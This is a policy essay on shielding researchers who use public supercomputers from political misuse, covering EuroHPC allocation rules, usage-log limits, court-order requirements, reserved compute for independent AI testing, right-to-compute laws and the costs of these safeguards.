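The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership between the EU, national governments and private partners, buys supercomputers for shared use. Under a 2021 EU regulation, EuroHPC controls at most half of the computing time on the most powerful machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The countries that host the machines allocate the rest. A scientist whom EuroHPC turns down may therefore still get time on the same machine if she qualifies under the host country's rules.

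EuroHPC's share is mainly for civilian work, and peer review is the "guiding principle" for allocating it to researchers. The regular competition is open to every scientific field (EuroHPC JU, 2025), and a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals on scientific and technical excellence. Researchers who receive free computing time must make their results openly available (EuroHPC JU, *Access to EuroHPC Systems*), which makes it harder for officials to suppress an inconvenient finding.

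The regulation has two large exceptions. EuroHPC's governing board can write separate rules for projects it considers "strategic", and those rules need not require peer review. EuroHPC's director must also grant direct access when the EU asks for it in an emergency or for security and defence. Officials could use the first exception to move favoured projects ahead of a critic's, though neither exception lets them ban the critic's project.

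These exceptions will matter more as the machines grow. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets EuroHPC support "AI gigafactories", which EuroHPC JU (2026) describes as having more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. The EU can pay for up to 17% of the computing equipment and would receive the same share of the computing time. At a site with 100,000 chips, the maximum share would equal 17,000 chips, more than twelve times the number of H100-class chips in NAIRR's federally supported machines in January 2026. The governing board will again write special rules for strategic and security projects. Each site must give the board a yearly audit and data on how people used the EU's share.

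Researchers in Europe can also challenge a decision by complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot overturn decisions. They may also be able to sue, as the EU's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2026) shows.

The case concerned a EuroHPC grant for biomedical software, not computing time. In August 2022, EuroHPC rejected a proposal from eleven organisations because it scored 8 out of 15, below the minimum of 10. The applicants received the scores and the reviewers' comments, asked for an internal review and obtained parts of the reports on competing proposals. When the internal review failed, three of the eleven sued. EuroHPC argued that they could not sue without the others, but the court disagreed. By contrast, an American researcher whose university signed her grant agreement may not find a court willing to hear her contract claim.

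However, the judgment came in February 2026, three and a half years after the rejection. A researcher testing an AI model could win such a case long after everyone had stopped using the model.

### Limits on usage data

Not keeping records is the surest way to stop officials from misusing them. After a few months, an operator could delete the names of files and programs and keep only each project's total computing time. Chips that confirm a single fact about a job might eventually reduce the need for logs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such chips could also let outside auditors evaluate a model without seeing its weights.

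ACCESS already limits the use of its logs to administration, operations, accounting, monitoring and security, and it may share them with cooperating organisations only for the same purposes and only as necessary. These limits would probably prevent it from sending a minister a list of everyone testing the government's chatbot. But "monitoring" and "security" are broad terms, and the acceptable use policy sets no date for deleting the logs.

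Another safeguard would be to separate the people who run a computer from those who fund research. The funder needs to know how much time each project used, but rarely what a student typed. In the United States, universities hold the detailed logs for many NSF-funded machines. The separation is incomplete because NSF staff can read ACCESS applications and reviews, including those for rejected projects. ACCESS publishes only the names, institutions, titles, abstracts and allocation sizes of approved projects.

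A law could require police and intelligence agencies to get a court order before seeing the logs. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 already requires one for many customer records at companies that offer computing services to the public. Investigators must give a judge specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. They need only a subpoena for some basic information, such as a customer's name and connection times. It is unclear how far the law protects users of university supercomputers, because these machines are not open to the general public.

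Laws protecting library records are a closer model. In the 1970s and 1980s, FBI agents asked American librarians to report on readers who might be Soviet spies, much as Erich Bloch proposed to share lists of supercomputer users with intelligence agencies. Many librarians refused, and nearly every US state now has a library records law. A similar law for research computing could protect usage logs and rejected proposals, with an exception for emergencies.

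Operators could also publish the number of government requests they receive, as Google has done since 2010 and other large cloud companies now do. A useful report would name the agencies, show how often the operator refused, and include informal requests. A small computing centre might have to delay its report to avoid warning a suspect. US law restricts what companies may reveal about national-security demands but lets them give approximate numbers.

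### Independent providers and reserved time

Legal protections matter less if a rejected researcher can get compute elsewhere. In *Computing Commons* (2025), Davies and Vipra of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. They recommend coordinating nationally while preserving local autonomy, and protecting public compute programmes from industry lobbying. Their examples of decentralised computing include an Indian network of smaller providers and data centres owned by Chinese cities. Separate ownership does not guarantee independence, however, because the same party governs all those cities. Davies and Vipra also caution that decentralisation is unproven for very large national investments.

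The source of a provider's money matters as much as its legal form. NAIRR, ACCESS and the Genesis Mission all depend on the federal government. Empire AI, a group of New York universities with money from the state and private donors, could be an alternative for its members. Some researchers can also apply to use foreign machines. EuroHPC JU lists the United Kingdom among 44 countries and territories whose researchers can use its older supercomputers, so a British scientist whom AIRR rejects could apply there.

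A university with its own cluster needs no outside approval to use it, but few could support a project as large as the imagined researcher's. She would need 256 H100s for six weeks, or 85% of the 300-H100 cluster Princeton announced in 2024. Buying 256 H100s at roughly $30,000 each would cost about $7.7 million, nearly fifteen times as much as renting them for her project at $2 an hour each. Several universities could share that cost, but they might still refuse a controversial project to protect their federal grants.

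A programme could also reserve computing time for research critical of the government or the AI industry. No large programme appears to do this, though GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, urged Britain's review of public compute to support outside scrutiny of powerful models. Reserving 5% of the computing time in AIRR's 2026 call would have set aside 400,000 GPU-hours, enough for the imagined researcher and one or two smaller projects.

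If only critics qualified for the reserve, officials would be favouring an opinion, and in the United States they might violate the First Amendment. It would be safer to reserve computing time for independent tests of AI systems that governments use or large companies sell, whatever the tests find. An outside panel could set a minimum standard and choose among the qualifying projects by lottery.

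### Outside testing and the right to compute

A researcher with plenty of computing time may still be afraid to test a company's model, because she may have to break the company's terms of use to check whether it gives dangerous answers. The company could then close her account or sue her. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that companies could not exclude their critics.

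Some protection already exists for related work. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But the department can withdraw this policy, and even while it is in force, companies can still sue and it might not cover a test for political bias. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms but does not create a general right to test AI models. The imagined researcher has less to fear because she can download her model, though its licence may still restrict what she does with it.

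"Right to compute" laws protect the use of computers more generally. Montana passed the first such law, proposed by state senator Daniel Zolnikov, in 2025. Any state restriction on owning or using private computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on free speech. The law would make it hard for Montana to require a licence for every small cluster.

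The law would do much less for a researcher who owns no chips, because it does not entitle anyone to public compute. It also cannot override federal law, so it would not have stopped export controls or a national licensing system. It could weaken public protection if companies used it to challenge state safety rules. A court would then have to decide whether the danger was serious enough to justify the rule and whether a milder one would work.

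### Would the safeguards have changed past cases?

| Case | Most useful safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 grant dispute | The same published conditions for every grant, with no prepublication review | Adleman would probably have received his grant without the review condition |
| 1985 access clause | Operators independent of the funder | Changed the outcome: universities refused to sign and the NSF softened the clause |
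| 2025 terminations | An independent appeal, with funding continuing until the decision | Would probably have saved many existing grants, but not future funding |
| NAIRR usage data | Early deletion, limits on sharing, and court orders | No known misuse to prevent, but officials would have less opportunity |
| 2026 cryptography request | Public reports of government requests | Would probably not have prevented a pause, but could have exposed its terms |

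Expert review alone would not have been a sufficient safeguard in 1980 or 2025. In 1980 the NSF agreed to fund Adleman but added a condition after the NSA objected. In 2025 the NSF cancelled grants that had already passed review. Most of ACCESS's protections likewise apply when researchers first request computing time, so they would do little for someone who loses access halfway through an experiment.

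A rule requiring uniform conditions would have helped Adleman because the NSF would have had to drop the review requirement or impose it on everyone. Imposing it on everyone would have given mathematicians and computer scientists across the country reason to object. A rule requiring written reasons would have helped less, because Adleman already knew why he faced the condition.

Written reasons would have been more valuable in 2025. Specific explanations might have shown which cancelled projects officials had misread, and would have given researchers evidence for their First Amendment claims. But reasons alone would not have restored the money for salaries. An appeal would have helped only if the body hearing it was outside the NSF and funding continued during the appeal. University of California researchers got many grants back, but only after about two months and a court order.

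In 1985 the universities had bargaining power because the NSF needed them to run its supercomputers. ACCESS's current eligibility rules are milder than the original clause because they exclude people associated with particular organisations or with state sponsors of terrorism, not every citizen of a rival country. Under them, the two Czech researchers the NSF identified might have kept their access. A rule requiring a court order would also have blocked Bloch's plan to share user lists.

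Limits like those in ACCESS's policy would be a good start for NAIRR. It is unclear how far ACCESS's policy already protects NAIRR users on the same machines. The operations centre could adopt such limits without new legislation, but only Congress could prevent a later director from removing them.

The cryptography request is the hardest case. Rules on allocating public compute would not have helped, because the companies owned or rented their computers and reportedly agreed to pause, and Montana's law would not have applied to a federal request. A report published six months later could have stated which agency asked for the pause, how long it lasted and whether the companies felt free to refuse, without describing the attacks. Independent machines might have let academics continue similar work, but that could have made matters worse if the work involved the most dangerous attacks.

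### What the safeguards would cost

Careful review takes time. EuroHPC's peer review takes about one month for AI projects and six months for the largest requests, and successful applicants to the regular competition can wait four months for access. An ACCESS appeal can add six weeks, as long as the imagined researcher's whole experiment, if the applicant uses all four weeks to file and the reviewers take the expected two to respond. Programmes can save time by approving small projects quickly and checking some of them later, but the same approach is riskier for projects that need thousands of chips.

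Some safeguards against political misuse would weaken security. Intruders can go unnoticed for months, and an operator that has already deleted its logs may not be able to tell what they stole. Waiting for a judge to approve access to records could also give a thief time to finish copying a model. Emergency exceptions would reduce these risks, but officials would have to justify each use to a judge afterwards, or the exception could become the normal way to obtain records.

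Independence from politicians can also leave established researchers in control. ACCESS lets people with computing allocations serve on its review committee, and experts may prefer methods that resemble their own. In its 2026 call, Britain asked applicants for evidence that they had already used GPUs and needed more. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it favours people who already have access. Lotteries and separate competitions for newcomers would help, although they would sometimes reject a stronger project.

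Voters would also have less say over how the government spends their money. If scientists control the whole budget, the public can do little when those scientists neglect a disease or fund work that few people value. Elected officials should therefore be able to set budgets and broad priorities. But they can define a priority so narrowly that it excludes their critics, for instance by funding safety tests on every chatbot except the government's own.

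Public compute can also support dangerous research, so GovAI suggested additional review for larger requests. Scientists should not be able to avoid that review by claiming academic freedom. But a panel that refuses a project as too dangerous should have to explain the danger in writing, and a second panel with the necessary security clearances should be able to check whether that explanation is true.
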